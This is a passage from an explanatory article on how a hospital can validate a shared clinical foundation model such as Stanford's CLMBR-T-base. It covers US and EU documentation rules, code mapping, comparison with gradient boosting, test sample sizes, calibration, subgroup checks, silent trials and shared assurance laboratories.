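American rules have required some documentation, mostly from software vendors. Under the federal HTI-1 rule, makers of certified health-record software had until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes" for decision-support tools. These include a tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). For predictive tools, the duty applies when the developer supplies the tool as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

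In December 2025, ONC, the agency responsible, proposed abolishing these "model card" requirements. The proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the government's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. HHS, ONC's parent department, expected the whole package to save $1.53 billion.

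ONC has since issued a final rule and a fact sheet that lists the criteria it removed or revised (ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*). A hospital that relies on its vendor's model cards should check that list before assuming that the requirement to provide them was kept or removed.

Engineers who adapt a model to a new hospital need to know about its training data, and they have few ways to find out besides the model card, though the agency may be right that few doctors read the card before acting on an alert.

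The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess. The provider of such a system will have to document how it chose and prepared the training data, tell users how accurate the system is, and monitor it in use, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

Neither set of rules seems to apply directly to a shared encoder. Stanford does not supply its weights as part of certified record software, and an encoder that outputs 768 numbers has no medical purpose until someone adds a prediction head. The AI Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research. Its rules for general-purpose models are aimed at much larger systems, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training. Stanford's pre-training took about four days on one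 Nvidia V100 processor, which could have performed at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time.

The European rules can still apply to an encoder indirectly. A company that builds a high-risk product from someone else's component must agree in writing with the supplier on the information it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but a download restricted to non-commercial use would probably not qualify. A hospital that adds its own head to the encoder and uses the result on patients may become the provider, and would then need information about the training data that only the source site has.

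### Permission, codes and lost events

A hospital should check permission before anything else, because mapping records to a new vocabulary can take months. Stanford's non-commercial agreement lets researchers evaluate CLMBR-T-base, but a hospital that wants to use the model in care needs to find out whether it can get other terms. If it can't, it should stop or treat the work purely as research. The hospital also needs permission to use its own patients' records, particularly for continued pre-training. That permission may cover one purpose and not another, as the dispute over England's Foresight model showed.

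The hospital should next check how many of its codes the model can process, counting diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures separately. An overall figure can hide a failure in one category, as with the drugs in Pavia. Somebody who knows the local codes should also review a sample of the mappings. Raehse and colleagues left out codes they could not map and warn that some of their mappings may be wrong because documentation was missing.

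The share of codes lost is a poor guide to the share of events lost. In Pavia, Nicora and colleagues matched 69% of laboratory test codes, but 21 codes accounted for half of all recorded results. If the model can read all 21, the hospital keeps at least half of its results, but if it cannot read several of them, the loss could be much larger than 31%. In the oncology department, ten codes made up 99.2% of the entries in one database table, so a single failed match could remove a large part of that table.

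The hospital should also calculate the share of events lost for each patient. Suppose two hospitals each lose 30% of their events, but at one every patient loses 30%, while at the other a third of patients lose 90% and the rest lose nothing. The averages are the same, but the model has almost no information about a third of the second hospital's patients.

Published transfers do not support a single cut-off for the share of events a model can drop. A Toronto model that dropped 69% of Boston's events still made useful predictions, and the Stanford model did better than code counts in UK Biobank with only a quarter of the events. A hospital has a better reason to stop when the prediction depends on the missing codes. For example, a hospital that wants to predict how long cancer patients will stay should not expect much from a model that drops most of their chemotherapy codes.

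### Comparing the model with a simple local one

The next step is to compare the borrowed model with one the hospital could easily build. The obvious choice is gradient boosting on patients' test results and counts of the hospital's own codes, including codes the shared model cannot read.

A large pre-trained model will not necessarily predict well. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in Boston from basic patient details and the first 24 hours of vital signs in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*. They compared Moment, a frozen general-purpose encoder that its developers had pre-trained on 13 million time series, with plain hourly averages and with a small network trained on the Boston data.

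| Input to the final predictor | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment embedding | 0.734 | 0.320 | 88.8% |
| Hourly averages | 0.854 | 0.519 | 89.9% |
| Embedding from the locally trained network | 0.878 | 0.593 | 91.0% |

Moment was not built for medical records, so this result is weak evidence about CLMBR-T-base, but it does show how much a hospital could lose by skipping the comparison. Accuracy is not very useful for that comparison because most patients survive, so a poor model can be almost as accurate as a good one.

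The result of the comparison will depend on how many labelled cases the hospital has. Even at Stanford, Wornow and colleagues found that CLMBR-T-base beat boosting in every group of tasks only up to 64 positive and 64 negative examples. With more examples, boosting was better at predicting new diagnoses. If the shared model does no better than boosting in a fair test, the hospital has little reason to continue.

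In their review, Wornow and colleagues also recommend evaluating a model on the patients staff would have time to act on. If a team of nurses can visit 20 patients a day, the hospital should count how many of the 20 highest-ranked patients went on to have the predicted outcome. One model may have a higher AUROC than another only because it is better at ranking low-risk patients, whom the nurses wouldn't have visited anyway.

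### How many cases a test needs

Even a large hospital can have too few cases for a convincing comparison. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 216 of the 37,960 Toronto children died in hospital, so the 15% of patients kept for testing would have included only about 32 deaths.

| Outcome in Toronto | Expected test cases | AUROC, boosting (95% interval) | AUROC, frozen Stanford model (95% interval) |
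|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 917 | 0.866 (0.853–0.879) | 0.815 (0.800–0.830) |
| Readmission | 341 | 0.783 (0.755–0.809) | 0.774 (0.747–0.799) |
| Severe anaemia | 161 | 0.919 (0.898–0.938) | 0.918 (0.897–0.937) |
| Death | 32 | 0.893 (0.815–0.953) | 0.941 (0.902–0.971) |
| Very low sodium | 14 | 0.783 (0.579–0.957) | 0.925 (0.880–0.963) |

The intervals are narrow enough to show that boosting performed best for long stays, but for very low sodium they are so wide that boosting could be anything from barely useful to excellent.

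When patients without the outcome greatly outnumber those with it, a standard approximation for the uncertainty is

standard error ≈ A × √[(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × n)],

where A is the AUROC and n is the number of cases in the test set. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With an AUROC of 0.90 and 32 deaths, that is ±0.07, close to what Guo and colleagues report for boosting.

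The published interval for the Stanford model on low sodium may also be too narrow. It is about ±0.04, while the formula gives about ±0.10. Guo and colleagues calculated their interval by resampling the test patients many times. If all 14 children happened to be easy to recognise, every resample will contain only easy cases, and the interval will be too narrow.

A hospital can use the formula to work out how many cases its test needs. Measuring an AUROC of 0.90 to within 0.05 takes about 66 cases, and measuring it to within 0.02 takes about 410. At Toronto's death rate, a children's hospital with 10,000 admissions a year has about 57 deaths a year, so it would need 14 months of test data for the rougher estimate and seven years for the finer one. Many of the differences between models in published transfers are no larger than 0.02.

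Comparing two models on the same patients removes much of the noise, because patients who are hard for one model are often hard for the other. Cross-validation also helps. The hospital divides its patients into, say, five groups, trains the head on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been tested. All 216 Toronto deaths would then count, and the formula gives about ±0.03 instead of ±0.07. This slightly understates the uncertainty, since the five heads share most of their training data. Cross-validation takes little compute with a frozen encoder, because only the head has to be retrained. With continued pre-training, the hospital should also keep each test group out of the pre-training data, which means repeating that compute-heavy step five times.

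### Calibration and subgroups

If the model ranks patients well, the hospital should check whether its predicted risks match how often outcomes occur, using recent patients whose data it did not use to train or adjust the head. Good calibration elsewhere is weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated at the new hospital. In Toronto and Boston, the frozen Stanford model was better calibrated than boosting. But in a study of antibiotic decisions, Raehse and colleagues found that models that process a sequence of days ranked rare outcomes somewhat better than simpler models but predicted risks less reliably.

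Small numbers limit this test as well. If a model predicts 32 deaths and 32 children die, the 95% interval for the expected number of deaths runs from about 22 to 45, so the model could be overstating the risk by nearly half or understating it by almost a third. A hospital that cannot rule out errors of that size should not let a fixed risk threshold trigger treatment, although it might still use the model's ranking of patients to decide whose chart a doctor reads first.

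Yu and colleagues compare subgroups using two ratios. The first divides the lowest share of patients flagged in any group by the highest. The second makes the same comparison for the share of true cases caught and for the false-alarm rate, then takes the smaller result. Suppose a model catches 80% of deaths among younger patients and 60% among older ones, with false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. Those comparisons give 0.75 and 0.50, so the second ratio is 0.50. A value of 1 would mean equal rates across groups.

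The second measure is more useful here. Older patients die more often, so a good model should flag more of them, and the first measure would penalise it for that.

Age, sex and race are the usual groups to compare. For a borrowed model, a hospital should add the patients whose records lost the most events in mapping, since the source site could not have tested the model on them. But dividing 32 deaths into four groups leaves about eight in each, far too few for a reliable score. With numbers that small, the hospital will learn more by having a doctor read the records of the patients the model missed and look for something they have in common.

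Some outcomes are too rare at the new site to be worth predicting. Raehse and colleagues point out that switching from intravenous to oral antibiotics is a common prediction target in research on adults but happens much less often in children. A hospital should count how often an outcome occurs among its own patients before adopting it as a target from another hospital.

### Privacy audits, silent trials and later checks

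The source site has to run the main privacy audit, because only it knows which patients were in the training data. A target site can ask for the results, including which attacks were tried and the risk to the most exposed patients as well as the average risk. CLMBR-T-base's developers acknowledge that they have no solid theoretical guarantee of privacy and instead describe precautions, such as de-identifying the data and reading every text string in the vocabulary.

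Without an audit, the cautious course is to store the weights as securely as patient records and not share them. The same applies to any version the hospital adapts through continued pre-training.

The last step before clinical use is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live records but staff do not see its predictions. This can expose problems that do not show up in a research database, such as test results that arrive hours after their timestamps, or event names that differ from those in the research copy. Within days, the hospital can compare the share of events lost and the spread of predicted risks with those in its earlier tests. If either has clearly changed, the hospital should find out why before going further.

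Checking accuracy in a silent trial takes much longer than checking the data feed. The Toronto cohort had 216 deaths in a little under five years, or about 11 every three months, though the true figure is somewhat higher because the study counted only one admission per patient. A three-month trial would therefore reveal a broken data feed but would include too few deaths to detect a modest loss of accuracy. For rare outcomes, the hospital has to keep measuring accuracy after the model goes into use.

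Measurements of a model's accuracy are harder to interpret once doctors act on its warnings. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the model appears to have raised a false alarm. Some hospitals may therefore want a long silent period, in which the model runs but doctors don't see its output, even though this delays any benefit.

After the initial tests, a hospital should recheck the model both on a schedule and whenever its data systems change. A new laboratory machine, a revised code list or an upgrade to the record software can alter the model's input overnight. Ye and colleagues also stress that updating a foundation model requires careful revalidation. Updating a shared encoder can affect every head built on it, because the numbers in the new embedding may not represent the same things as those in the old one. A hospital with 30 heads would have to retrain and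 retest all 30, or keep running the old encoder.

### Hospitals too small to test alone

This work requires staff who understand coding, statistics and the hospital's databases. Hospitals with the fewest records stand to gain the most from a shared model, but they are the least likely to have such staff or enough cases for a test.

Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 *JAMA* proposal for a shared testing service, a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would evaluate medical AI. A laboratory could audit a model's privacy with the source site's help, publish the model's exact vocabulary and timing rules, and test it on patients from many hospitals. It would need to do most of this only once. At present, every hospital that downloads CLMBR-T-base has to work out for itself how many codes the model can read.

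Pooling patients across hospitals would solve much of the sample-size problem, but it can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 20 deaths each, and the model's AUROC is 0.90 at nine of them and 0.70 at the tenth. The average is 0.88, which looks fine, so the tenth hospital could miss the model's poor performance on its own patients.

A certificate from such a laboratory might also encourage hospitals to skip their own tests. Fees and delays could favour large companies over university groups that give their models away. Independence is another problem, because the people best able to run such a laboratory often build models themselves. Nigam Shah, first author on the *JAMA* proposal, leads the Stanford group that released CLMBR-T-base. A certificate would also apply only to the weights that the laboratory tested, so it would not cover a model after continued pre-training,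 which changes the weights and produced the clearest gains in Toronto and Boston.

These objections are good reasons not to let a certificate replace local testing, but shared laboratories can still help. Twenty deaths are too few to tell an AUROC of 0.88 from one of 0.90, but they are usually enough to reveal a drop to 0.70, because the interval around 0.70 would run from about 0.57 to 0.83. A small hospital could rely on a laboratory to compare models precisely, and use its own few cases to check for a large drop in performance.
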